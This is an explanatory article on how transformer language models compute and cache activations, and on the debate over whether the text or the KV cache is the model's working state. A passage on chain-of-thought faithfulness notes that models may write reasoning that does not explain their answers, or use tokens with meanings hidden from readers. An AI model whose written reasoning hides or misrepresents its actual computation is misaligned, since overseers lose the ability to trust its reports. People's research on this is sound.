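# Intermediate activations as the hidden state of transformer language models

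## What a transformer computes at each position and what it keeps

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. To write a reply, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again, repeating this until it produces a token that marks the end. The transformer dates from 2017 and was originally designed for machine translation. Almost all large language models now use some variant of it.

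As it processes text, the network computes many intermediate vectors (lists of numbers) called activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, activations depend on the text. Each new prediction uses activations from all the earlier tokens as well as the last token the model wrote.

There are two ways to describe what the model carries from one token to the next. One is that the text is the state, because anyone with the text and the weights can recompute the vectors. The other is that the vectors are the state, because the next computation uses them directly. "Working state" means whatever the model's next computation depends on, apart from the fixed weights, so the term covers both. People disagree about which description is better, but they agree on the mechanics, and much of the argument depends on them.

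### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "thanks for all the", which might become the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number is an arbitrary label for a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, the first vector the network works with. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google DeepMind with about four billion weights, the table has 262,144 rows of 2,560 numbers each, according to the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page.

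An embedding depends only on the token, so a transformer has to represent word order separately. The 2017 design added a second vector that encoded the token's position in the sequence. Many newer models, including Gemma 3, instead rotate some of the vectors inside the network by an angle that depends on that position.

A token's position is its place in the sequence, and the network computes a separate column of vectors for each position. Each column passes through a stack of layers, 34 in Gemma 3 4B and 96 in the largest GPT-3. All columns use the same weights at a given layer.

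Each column carries one vector up through the layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing of its own. At any layer, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers below have added, and whatever one layer writes stays available to the layers above unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a network do this by reading a piece of information and writing its negative back into the stream. The reason may be limited space, since a single layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and dozens of layers share the stream.

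### One layer, step by step

Inside a layer, two additions take place. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i as it enters the layer, and let "norm" stand for a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a manageable range. Then:

aᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(norm(x₁), …, norm(xᵢ))

yᵢ = aᵢ + FeedForward(norm(aᵢ))

The vector yᵢ is the input to the next layer. Jurafsky and Martin use these equations in slightly different notation, as does *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Some models add to these equations. Gemma 3, for example, also normalises the output of each of the two steps before adding it to the stream.

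The feed-forward step expands the vector at one position to a larger width (10,240 numbers in Gemma 3 4B), applies a simple nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original width. Both this step and the rescaling use only the vector at position i. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so without it every prediction would depend on the current token alone. Elhage and colleagues analyze that case using a model with no layers, which can at best learn how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

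Attention uses three vectors per position. With nᵢ as shorthand for norm(xᵢ), the layer computes:

query: qᵢ = nᵢWq

key: kᵢ = nᵢWk

value: vᵢ = nᵢWv

Here Wq, Wk and Wv are matrices of fixed weights. The query stands for what position i looks for, the key for what other positions can find it by, and the value for what it passes on. The layer then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i:

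scoreᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The dot product in the numerator is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The number d is the length of the key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

wᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / (exp(scoreᵢ₁) + … + exp(scoreᵢᵢ))

With these weights the layer takes an average of the values, multiplies it by one more weight matrix, Wo, and adds the outcome to the stream at position i:

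outputᵢ = (wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + … + wᵢᵢvᵢ)Wo

A layer runs this procedure several times in parallel with different matrices. Each copy is an attention head, and the outputs of all the heads go into the same stream. Each layer of Gemma 3 4B has eight query heads, which share four sets of keys and values to save memory.

Suppose a head can look at two positions, and suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that values have only two numbers each. The first position has the value (4, 0) and the second has (0, 4). The scores favour the first position and give it a weight of 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the second. (Softmax produces this split when the first score exceeds the second by about 1.1.) Before the final multiplication by Wo, the head's result is:

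0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1)

Now change the value at the first position to (0, 4) and leave the queries and keys alone:

0.75 × (0, 4) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (0, 3) + (0, 1) = (0, 4)

The weights are the same as before, but the result has nothing left in its first coordinate. Someone who looked only at the attention weights, which are the focus of most diagrams of attention, would see no difference between the two cases. Elhage and colleagues argue more generally that which positions a head reads from is entirely separable from what it reads there. They suggest a thought experiment in which one runs a model, records all its attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen. In the models they study, which have attention but no feed-forward steps, the frozen model computes a linear function of the tokens.

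To know what information a head has picked up, one needs the values as well as the tokens it attends to and their weights. A value depends on more than the word at its position.

### Why one word can have many keys and values

If each word is a single token, "bank" has the same position and the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank". Its query, key and value in the first layer are computed from that embedding and position, so they are also the same in both phrases. But attention in the first layer also mixes in the value of the previous word, which is "river" in one phrase and "savings" in the other. Once the attention output is added to the residual stream at "bank", the stream differs between the two phrases. Every later layer computes its keys and values from the changed stream, so a later position that attends to "bank" in the second layer or above receives different vectors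 in the two phrases.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) contrasts transformers with word2vec, an earlier technique that gave "bank" one vector for all its uses. On one account, that vector is roughly an average of the word's senses, weighted by how common each is. A transformer also starts with a shared vector, but then adjusts it to fit the context. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) uses this difference in trying to recover what a person is reading from electrical signals on the scalp. It trains a decoder to match vectors from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The decoder can benefit from following the story if those vectors come from layer 20 of the model's 32 layers, but not if they are the input embeddings, which contain no information about the story.

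*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared three models, ranging from GPT-2 Small with 117 million weights to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In all three, the vectors for two senses of an ambiguous word differed most in the middle layers and then partly converged, while the predictions the models would make from those vectors kept moving apart and differed most in the final layers. Activation patching, which means replacing activations in one run with those from another and observing the effect, showed that the small differences in the late layers drove the output.

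This result is a problem for measuring similarity by the angle between two vectors, as search and clustering tools commonly do. Two activations can be nearly alike on that measure and still lead to different next words. Jurafsky and Martin's description of the residual stream fits this pattern, though they do not discuss the experiment. They say the stream mostly represents the current token in the lower layers and usually represents the next token near the top.

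### Why earlier activations never change

The attention sum above includes only positions up to i, even when the computer processes the whole text at once. In practice, a program computes the scores for all pairs of positions together, then sets every score from a position to a later one to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Training needs this step, called the causal mask, because a model that could look ahead would copy the next word instead of learning to predict it. The models that generate text, often called decoder-only models, use the mask, while other kinds of transformer omit it and attend in both directions.

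Because of the mask, adding a token to the end of the text changes no activation at any earlier position. This property matters more for the question of state than anything else in the design, and *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states it formally as "causal prefix invariance". It follows by induction over the layers. The embedding at position i depends only on token i. In each layer, attention at position i reads only positions 1 to i, and the feed-forward step reads only position i. So if the stream entering a layer at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, the stream leaving the layer does too.

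People reread, or at least revise their idea of a word when the rest of the sentence comes in. A transformer's vectors for that word stay as they were. Jurafsky and Martin use a pair of sentences that bring this out:

- The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired.
- The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide.

"It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and to the road in the second. But the sentences are identical up to "too", so the activations at "it" are the same in both at every layer. Those vectors may well contain information about both the chicken and the road. Any computation that resolves the reference must happen at "tired" or "wide", or at a later position, where both the new word and the stored vectors for "it" are available.

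*ICA Lens* (2026) splits residual-stream vectors from a real model into statistically independent components and labels them. One test sentence mentions a bank with counters, accounts and vaults, and then a second bank made of earth that holds a river in place. At the second "bank", the active components included *Financial*, *Department* and *Investment*. This is expected, even though this bank is a riverbank, because the words about earth and the river come after the token and everything before it was about money. The same analysis found components for local grammar as well as meaning, including one for words that follow "a".

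### From the last vector to the next token

After the top layer, the model predicts the next token by multiplying the final vector at the last position by another large matrix, the unembedding, which in many models is the transpose of the embedding table. This gives one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample at random, sometimes from only the k most likely tokens.

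Picking a token reduces the probabilities of 262,144 tokens to one number, the index of the chosen token. That index enters the bottom of a new column as an ordinary embedding. The text does not record how much more probable the token was than the alternatives, or whether it came from the model or a user, unless a marker in the text shows the source.

### Processing a prompt and generating

Running a model has two phases. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, explains them with the prompt "Time flies". In the first phase, called prefill, both tokens are already available, so the model can process their columns in parallel, one layer after another. The column above "flies" yields a prediction, from which the program picks a token, say "fast". In the second phase, called generation, the model computes one column at a time, starting with the one above "fast". It cannot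 start the next column until it has finished this one and the program has chosen another token.

Because of the causal mask, adding "fast" after "Time flies" doesn't change what the network computes at the first two positions. Programs therefore store the keys and values from every layer, which are all that later positions need from earlier ones, instead of running the whole text through the network again. This store is called the KV cache. For "fast", each layer computes a new query, key and value, compares the query with the stored keys and the new one, averages the values, weighted by the results, and adds the new key and value to the cache.

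Caching greatly reduces computation. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts the operations for a text of n tokens. Without a cache, the feed-forward operations grow with n² and the attention operations with n³. With a cache, they grow with n and n², respectively. Attention still requires a lot of computation because the model compares each new query with every stored key.

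Programs do not cache queries, because each query is used only at the position where it was computed. They also discard the residual stream once they have stored the keys and values derived from it. An earlier position can therefore influence later ones only through its keys and values at each layer and through the written token.

The exception is what the last layer adds to the stream. Each layer computes its keys and values from the stream as it enters that layer, so the last layer's addition has no keys and values of its own. *When Hidden States Drift* (2026), a paper about speeding up generation, points out that there is no later layer to cache keys and values for the top vector. Later positions can read what a position computed before the last layer, but what the last layer adds reaches them only through the choice of token.

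"Cache" has several meanings in computing. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes the KV cache, which holds vectors that the model derived from the context, from prompt caching, where a company keeps those vectors so that another request with the same opening can skip the prefill. Both are different from the memory cache inside a processor. A company can run many conversations on one copy of the weights, but Sebastian Raschka notes that each active conversation needs its own KV cache. Two chats running at once on a server therefore share the weights but differ in their texts and caches.

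A cache normally holds data that can be retrieved or recomputed if lost. The cached keys and values fit this description, since a program can delete them and recompute them from the text, though this takes time.

### How much a model stores per token

For Gemma 3 4B one can compare the sizes directly. The model normally uses two bytes for each number.

| Quantity at one position | Calculation | Size |
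|---|---|---|
| Keys and values in the KV cache | 34 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes | 139,264 bytes |
| One residual-stream vector | 2,560 numbers × 2 bytes | 5,120 bytes |
| Choice of one token | 1 out of 262,144, or 2¹⁸ | 18 bits (2.25 bytes) |

The cache entry for one token is about 27 times as large as a residual-stream vector and almost 62,000 times as large as the number that identifies the token. The figures in the table need careful interpretation, although at first glance they seem to show that the state is in the activations rather than the text.

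The residual stream takes up 5,120 bytes per position at a single layer. Each position has a different vector at the input to each of the 34 layers, and together these vectors would take up 174,080 bytes, more than the keys and values computed from them. The choice of a token carries at most 18 bits of information, which is the amount if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. When the model is nearly certain what comes next, as in the middle of a familiar phrase, the token adds only a small fraction of a bit to the information in the earlier text.

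The total of 139,264 bytes per token includes 4,096 bytes for every layer, but not all layers give access to the whole text. Five are global, meaning that a position can attend to all earlier text, and the other 29 are local, with a window of 1,024 tokens. Once a token has dropped out of the window, later positions can read it directly only through the five global layers, whose entries for that token take up 20,480 bytes. Older text can still affect the local layers indirectly, through nearer positions that have already taken in information from it.

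The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) gives memory as the reason for this design. In a test model with two billion weights and 32,000 tokens of context, the cache added 60% to the memory the model needed when every layer was global. With one global layer for every three local ones and a window of 1,024 tokens, it added less than 15%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before, hardly changed when the team made global layers rarer or, within limits, shortened the window. The larger cache may still have held useful information, because the team trained separate models for the comparison, and a model trained with a smaller cache can learn to manage with less. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, most of which may need little from far back in the text. Still, the result shows that designers can remove most of the cache and lose very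 little of the ability it seemed to support.

Comparisons between models also suggest that the bytes stored per token don't measure how much a model extracts from each word. By Raschka's figures, Qwen3 8B has twice as many weights as Gemma 3 4B but stores only slightly more per token, 147,456 bytes of keys and values. LLaMA 2 13B, an older model, needs 819,200 bytes by the formula in How To Scale Your Model. That is nearly six times as much as Gemma 3 4B, but LLaMA 2 probably doesn't extract six times as much from each word. Each of its 40 query heads has its own keys and values, whereas in LLaMA 3 8B, a later model, 32 query heads share eight sets.

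The size of a cache therefore doesn't measure how much useful information it holds. In the global layers of Gemma 4 31B, part of the cache can be computed from the rest, because the key and the value both come from a single projection of the residual stream. The value is that projection after normalisation. The key is the value multiplied by fixed weights, with a rotation for position applied to a quarter of its entries. The usual software stores both in full, at 512 numbers each, or 1,024 for each head and token. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) describes a cache that keeps only 640 numbers (the whole value and the 128 rotated entries of the key) and computes the key's other 384 entries from the value. On 432 test questions, this changed two final answers, which is within the run-to-run variation of the unmodified software. The value and the token's position determine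 the entire key, so 512 numbers would be enough. The cache includes the other 128 only so that existing attention code can read it without changes.

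## The view that the text is the model's state

In Gemma 4 31B, a program can compute part of the cache from the rest. In any transformer with a causal mask, a program with the weights can compute the whole cache from the text. On one view, this makes the text the model's state and the cache only a way to avoid repeating computation. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues defend this view in detail in *State over Tokens* (2025).

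Levy and colleagues came to this view through a question about chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer. Writing it improves the answers, but they cite evidence that it doesn't reliably explain them, even though it reads like an explanation. In some studies, models left out factors that had affected their answers. In others, researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got correct answers. If so, the tokens must help in some other way. Levy and colleagues propose that they are state, meaning material that the model's later computation needs in order to continue.

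### A function that reads everything and adds one token

Levy and colleagues treat the model as a fixed function M, which takes a whole sequence of tokens and returns one more. The sequence begins as the user's input, and each cycle appends a token to it:

S₀ = user input

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The sign ⊕ means appending the new token. M is a pure function, so it always returns the same output for the same input and keeps nothing between calls. Real systems often pick the token at random, which would break this rule. Levy and colleagues avoid this by treating the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, as part of the call.

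With the prompt "Time flies", the first call returns "fast" and the second call takes "Time flies fast". In the formula, only this sequence passes from one call to the next, which is why it is called the "sole carrier of information between cycles". The second call therefore has to recompute anything the network worked out in the first.

Programs with a KV cache store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them at each step, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge in a parenthesis. They reply that the cache contains no information beyond what the model would recompute from the tokens. This is correct in exact arithmetic, however large the cache is, because of the causal mask.

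*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) gives the same idea a mathematical form. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A language model looks like a Markov chain if the state is the whole text, but not if it is only the last word, because the next word depends on much more than that.

A model with only two tokens, 0 and 1, and a three-token context window has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states, one for each sequence of one to three tokens. From 01 it can move only to 010 or 011, with the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1. The state 010 fills the window, so the model has to delete the oldest token before adding another, and it moves to 100 or 101. Zekri and colleagues count about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries in the full table of such moves for GPT-3. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) uses a similar construction and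 notes that most of these sequences aren't meaningful language, so the number of states that matter is far smaller, though still enormous.

The proof requires only that the model turn a text into probabilities for the next token, so it covers every architecture. This includes recurrent neural networks, an older design that updates one vector, usually called the "hidden state", as it reads each word, provided the network always starts from the same vector. So a proof that the text can serve as a model's state doesn't rule out a second description in which vectors are the state.

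Zekri and colleagues also assume that once the window is full, the model processes the remaining tokens as if the deleted one had never been there. A program that drops the oldest cache entry and keeps the others doesn't meet this assumption, because the network computed the other entries while the deleted token was still in the window.

### The whiteboard

Levy and colleagues explain their view with a thought experiment. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word, until you have written the solution.

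You would probably write down intermediate results. You might do several calculations in your head and write only the last number, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. Someone who read the board later could easily misjudge how you had solved the problem. Levy and colleagues contrast the board with a scratchpad, a common metaphor for chains of thought. People use a scratchpad in addition to their memory, but the person in the room has only the board.

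Levy and colleagues address a weakness in the analogy in an "advanced note" in a shorter version written for the web. To match a real transformer, they ask the reader to imagine starting each cycle by rereading the board from the beginning and trying to predict each word along the way. Rereading reconstructs the mental work that led to each word. They add that some implementations store this work, but that the words fully determine it.

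In the original version of the story, a calculation that you do in your head and don't write down is gone after ten seconds. In the version corrected by the note, you redo the calculation whenever you reach that point on the board, and you can use the result while reading the words that come after it. This is closer to a transformer, in which later positions attend to the keys and values of earlier ones. The words still determine everything the model can use, but that can include results a reader wouldn't find in them.

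### Catalan numbers

To separate state from explanation, Levy and colleagues replace the language model with a much simpler function. The Catalan numbers are a sequence that comes up in counting problems. The first, C₀, is 1, and each later number comes from all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

Suppose a function reads the numbers so far and appends the next. Asked for the sixth, it produces 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and finally 42. The last step is:

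1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

The function needs the first five numbers to get the sixth, yet few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it got 42. The list doesn't show the multiplications. It doesn't even show that there were any, since other methods give the same list. (One can also divide 252, the number of ways to choose 5 things from 10, by 6.)

The list still determines the function's next number. If someone changes the 5 to a 6, the next number is 16 instead of 14. Similarly, editing a chain of thought could change the model's answer, although reading it may not reveal how the model reached that answer.

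Levy and colleagues then vary the function in two ways. The first variant computes two numbers per call but writes only the second, so the board shows 1, 5, 42. (The paper lists 1, 2, 5, which seems to be a slip.) Each call recomputes the numbers that were skipped, so anyone who took the board for a complete record would miss half of the sequence. The second variant adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, none of which is the number it stands for. This variant works just as well, and it subtracts 10 from the last number before reporting 42.

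By analogy, Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might mark something unrelated to reconsidering. The toy functions show that this is possible, but not that models do it. Levy and colleagues also point out, however, that learning from huge amounts of ordinary language may incline models to use words in roughly their ordinary senses.

To reach 42, the variant that skips numbers has to compute the skipped 2 a second time, because it reads only the written list. A transformer that had computed the 2 on the way to 5 might still have it in the cached keys and values at an earlier position. Both would write "1, 5, 42", so one would have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

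### Where differences between runs come from

Another argument for this view is that, with fixed weights and exact arithmetic, any difference between two runs of a model on the same prompt starts in the text. The activations are identical at every layer until the program randomly draws a different token in one of the runs. The draw happens outside the network, and its outcome enters the network only as the next token. A model therefore can't silently select a secret number that varies from run to run, which matters for games in which a model has to keep a secret.

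*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) supports this argument even though it takes the stored activations as the state. In its equations, the sampled token is an external input, and the old state and that token determine the new state exactly.

The condition of exact arithmetic matters because real computers round their numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The program always took the most probable token, which should remove all chance, but the runs produced 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City".

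The replies differed because the order of additions varied. A computer that keeps three digits adds 1,230 and 23.4 to get 1,250, and rounding errors like this can make a long sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of additions. Once Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were the same. This made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

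The cache can also change the order of addition. Some programs add up the contributions of earlier positions in blocks, with separate blocks for cached and new positions. With blocks of 32, a text with 80 cached positions and 48 new ones takes five blocks, while the same 128 positions processed together take four. A model that uses its cache may therefore produce slightly different results from one that recomputes everything, and occasionally the difference will change which of two closely scored tokens is chosen.

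On an ordinary server, the text doesn't determine the activations down to the last digit, so two runs on the same text can diverge even without sampling. This is an exception to the argument, but it doesn't give the activations a memory of their own, because the differences in the last digits reflect how busy the server was and carry no information about Feynman.

### Deleting the cache

Companies that run language models rely on the text in this way every day. When many users are active, a server can run out of memory for caches and have to pause some requests. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced the widely used serving program vLLM, describes one way to do this. The server deletes the cache of a paused request. When there is room again, it adds the tokens generated so far to the user's prompt and rebuilds all the keys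 and values in a single prefill pass. This can take much less time than the original generation because the model can process the tokens in parallel.

Servers still recompute the cache from the saved tokens when they resume a paused request. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) lists this as one of two current methods. The other is to copy the cache to the computer's main memory and load it back later. Recomputation can waste a lot of work when a server pauses the same request again after only a few new tokens.

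Caches that companies keep between requests don't last long. According to *kv cache*, a page of technical notes, Anthropic sells prompt caching with lifetimes of five minutes or an hour. A user can continue a conversation the next day because the service can process the saved transcript again.

These practices show that the text is enough to resume from, but a server can resume just as well by reloading a saved cache. Resuming from the text also requires the right weights, because another model could continue the same transcript but would compute different activations and might well continue it differently.

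### The main reply

The main objection is to Levy and colleagues' claim that the network's internal states are "recreated from scratch, exactly the same, in each cycle". A program could run a model this way, but one that uses a cache doesn't. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* states that the model "does not recompute the entire history".

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* goes further and argues that the cache is an internal state in the classical sense of systems theory, the mathematical study of systems that change over time. The model needs only the stored keys and values and the next token to compute the next set of keys and values. The proof uses the same property of the causal mask that Levy and colleagues use to argue that the cache adds no information.

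Many databases can rebuild their tables from a log of every change, and they do so after a crash, but queries normally read the tables. Similarly, the text determines what the cache contains, but the model normally reads the cache instead of reprocessing the earlier text.

Levy and colleagues could accept all of this and still hold that the tokens matter in a way the cache doesn't. One pass through the layers can do only a limited amount of work, and written tokens let the model build on it in further passes. How much that adds is partly a mathematical question. Other questions need experiments. One is whether programs can rebuild the activations exactly on real hardware; Qasim and colleagues rebuilt keys and values bit for bit from the residual stream. Another is whether a model can carry on when it keeps its activations and loses the text. A third is whether it uses results that it computed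 at earlier positions and never wrote down.

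## The view that the stored activations are the model's state

In systems theory, the state of a system is any set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines what the system will do. For example, if a vending machine sells drinks for two euros and has received 1.50 so far, that total and the next coin determine whether a drink comes out. The order in which the customer inserted the euro and the fifty cents doesn't matter, so the total is a state of the machine.

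The full list of coins would also count as a state, since the total can be calculated from it. A system can therefore have several states under this definition, and both views of language models can appeal to the definition. The reason to favour the total is that the machine's electronics store it and compare it with the price. On the view that the activations are the state, a model's cache corresponds to the total and its text to the list of coins. The comparison fails on size, because the total is shorter than the list, while a model's cache is thousands of times larger than its text.

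### The generation step as a transition

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* writes the generation step as two functions. Let Xₙ stand for the keys and values at every layer after n tokens, w for the next token, and z for the scores the model then gives to every candidate for the token after w:

Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w)

z = η(Xₙ, w)

The proof goes through the layers one at a time. If the cache holds entries for "Time flies" and the new token is "fast", the first layer's output depends only on "fast" and on that layer's part of the cache. The second layer combines this output with its own part of the cache, and so on up to the top vector, which gives z. None of these steps requires the tokens "Time" and "flies", and φ adds the new keys and values to the cache.

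The paper calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic". Its proof that the cache is sufficient is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the cache is minimal. If "minimal" means that nothing smaller would be sufficient, the claim is wrong for the global layers of Gemma 4 31B, where the value determines the key, so the cache doesn't need to store both.

The cache is also one token short of a complete state. When the program picks "fast", the cache still ends at "flies", because the network computes the entries for "fast" only in the next step. That step therefore needs both the cache and the new token, which the two formulas treat as an input. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* calls the token an action, a term from the mathematics of decision-making, and describes generation as a first-order process, meaning that each step depends directly only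 on the one before it. In terms of text alone, the same model is a process of order 100,000 or so, since each prediction can depend on that many earlier tokens.

Which description is more convenient depends on the purpose. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* switches from the activations to the text as the state when it proves that some models must eventually repeat themselves. The proof concerns a model that always picks the most probable token and drops the oldest token once its window is full. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, so one of them must eventually recur, and from then on the model repeats the same sequence.

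### What a running program passes to the network

The code in vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* implements the transition. For each turn of a conversation, the program converts the transcript into tokens, removes those the network has already processed, and passes the rest to the network with the stored cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) and *CryptoGen* (2026), a paper on generating text from encrypted data, describe generation in the same way.

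*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". Llama 3 70B stores 0.33 megabytes of keys and values per token, so with 100,000 tokens of context it must read about 33 gigabytes for each token it generates. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, reading from memory, not arithmetic, usually limits the speed of generation.

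Suppose a user's first message is "My name is Ann", and somebody changes "Ann" to "Eve" in the saved transcript but leaves the cache alone. If the user then asks what their name is, the model will use the keys and values it computed for "Ann". Serving programs normally prevent this by checking that the cache matches the text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made the opposite change. They altered the cached activations but left the text of the conversation as it was, and the model's answers changed.

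### Is the cache only a speed-up?

A transformer's prediction depends on the keys and values of the earlier tokens whether or not the program caches them. Without a cache, the program recomputes these vectors at the start of each step, and attention at the last position then reads them. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) remark in a footnote to *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that their argument for treating keys and values as a state applies equally to programs without a cache. Levy and colleagues object that a cache only saves computation, and most of the literature on caches treats it that way. This objection overestimates what changes without a cache, since the program only computes the same vectors many times instead of once.

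This reply shows that the next step depends on the activations. It does not show that they contain anything the text leaves open.

*Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence, about what the cache contains. The researchers used cached values to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. They averaged each token's values across all layers and tracked how the average changed from token to token. On TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems, the method scored 74.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Measures based on the model's output probabilities scored between 45 and 48. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the lead was much smaller, at 64.4 against 62.7.

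Their results for a second model, Qwen2 7B, are difficult to interpret, although they look more impressive. The cache method scored 84 on MATH, while the measures based on output probabilities scored between 12 and 16. Scores that far below 50 mean the measures are informative but inverted. Reversing them would give scores between 84 and 88, which equal or slightly exceed the cache method's score.

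So the cache of at least one model holds usable information about how well a solution is going. But Xing and colleagues also found that the cache is a poor general summary of a text. When they averaged it into a single vector and used that to sort texts by topic or sentiment, it did much worse than a model built for the purpose. And the fact that an outside program can extract information from the cache doesn't prove that the model itself uses that information.

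### Janus's two routes

The best-known informal version of this view is a 2025 post on X titled "How information flows through transformers", which has since spread through reposts and summaries. It was written by Janus, a pseudonymous writer associated with Anima Labs, a nonprofit that studies language models partly through what they say about themselves. In *A conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), members of the group cite "the Janus post" in response to a common objection to the idea that a language model could report on its own processing. The objection is that signals in a transformer only go from lower layers to higher ones, whereas looking back would seem to need a network with loops.

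Janus writes that information can move up through the layers at one position, in the residual stream, and forward from one position to any later one at the same layer, in the keys and values. *A conversation with Anima Labs* summarises the post as a point about output tokens, which the model takes in again as input. That loop exists, but Janus's forward route matters for the question of state because it doesn't pass through the written token.

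Janus also suggests that the values could pass on more or less everything in the residual stream at their layer. How plausible this is depends on the model. In LLaMA 2 13B, every head has its own values, and together they contain as many numbers as the stream. In Gemma 3 4B, the values at one layer contain 1,024 numbers and the stream 2,560, so a single layer can't pass on everything, though several layers together might pass on more. Keys and values can't contain more information than the stream they are computed from in any model, and Qasim and colleagues argue from this that the cache is redundant.

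### Counting the routes

The most quoted part of the post is a count of the routes information can take. Suppose some information starts in the keys and values at one position and reaches a position m places later through attention n layers higher. It passes through n + 1 attention steps, one at the starting layer and one at each of the n layers above. Each step can move it forward by any number of positions, including zero, and the moves must add up to m.

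With two positions and one layer to cover, there are two attention steps and three routes:

- It jumps two positions at the lower layer and then goes up.
- It jumps one position, goes up, and jumps one more.
- It goes up first and jumps two positions at the higher layer.

For the general case, write a dot for each of the m positions and a bar for each of the n moves up. The three routes become ••|, •|• and |••. Every arrangement of dots and bars is a different route, so the number of routes is the number of ways to choose which n of the m + n symbols are bars:

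C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! × n!)

For m = 2 and n = 1 this is 6 / (2 × 1) = 3. In a model with 96 layers that can all attend to the whole text, the number of routes from the first layer to the last across 210 tokens exceeds 10⁸⁰, a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The formula omits some routes, since at each layer information can go through the feed-forward step or past it.

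The number of routes depends only on the number of layers and positions, so it doesn't measure how much information a model retains. A model with random weights has exactly as many routes as a trained model of the same shape.

The routes also all add to one residual stream, which has the same number of dimensions however many routes lead there. If a number x arrives by two routes, one multiplying it by 0.5 and the other by 0.25, the result is 0.75x, which is still one number. If the second route multiplies it by −0.5 instead, the two contributions cancel. Attention weights also shrink most contributions. Three successive reads with a weight of 0.1 each leave a thousandth of the original, before the other matrices are applied.

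The count does support the claim that later positions can access results the network computed at earlier positions without having to get them from the written words. The view that a transformer cannot refer back to its earlier processing because it has no loops is therefore wrong about the architecture. Janus adds that experiments are needed to find out how models use these routes in practice.

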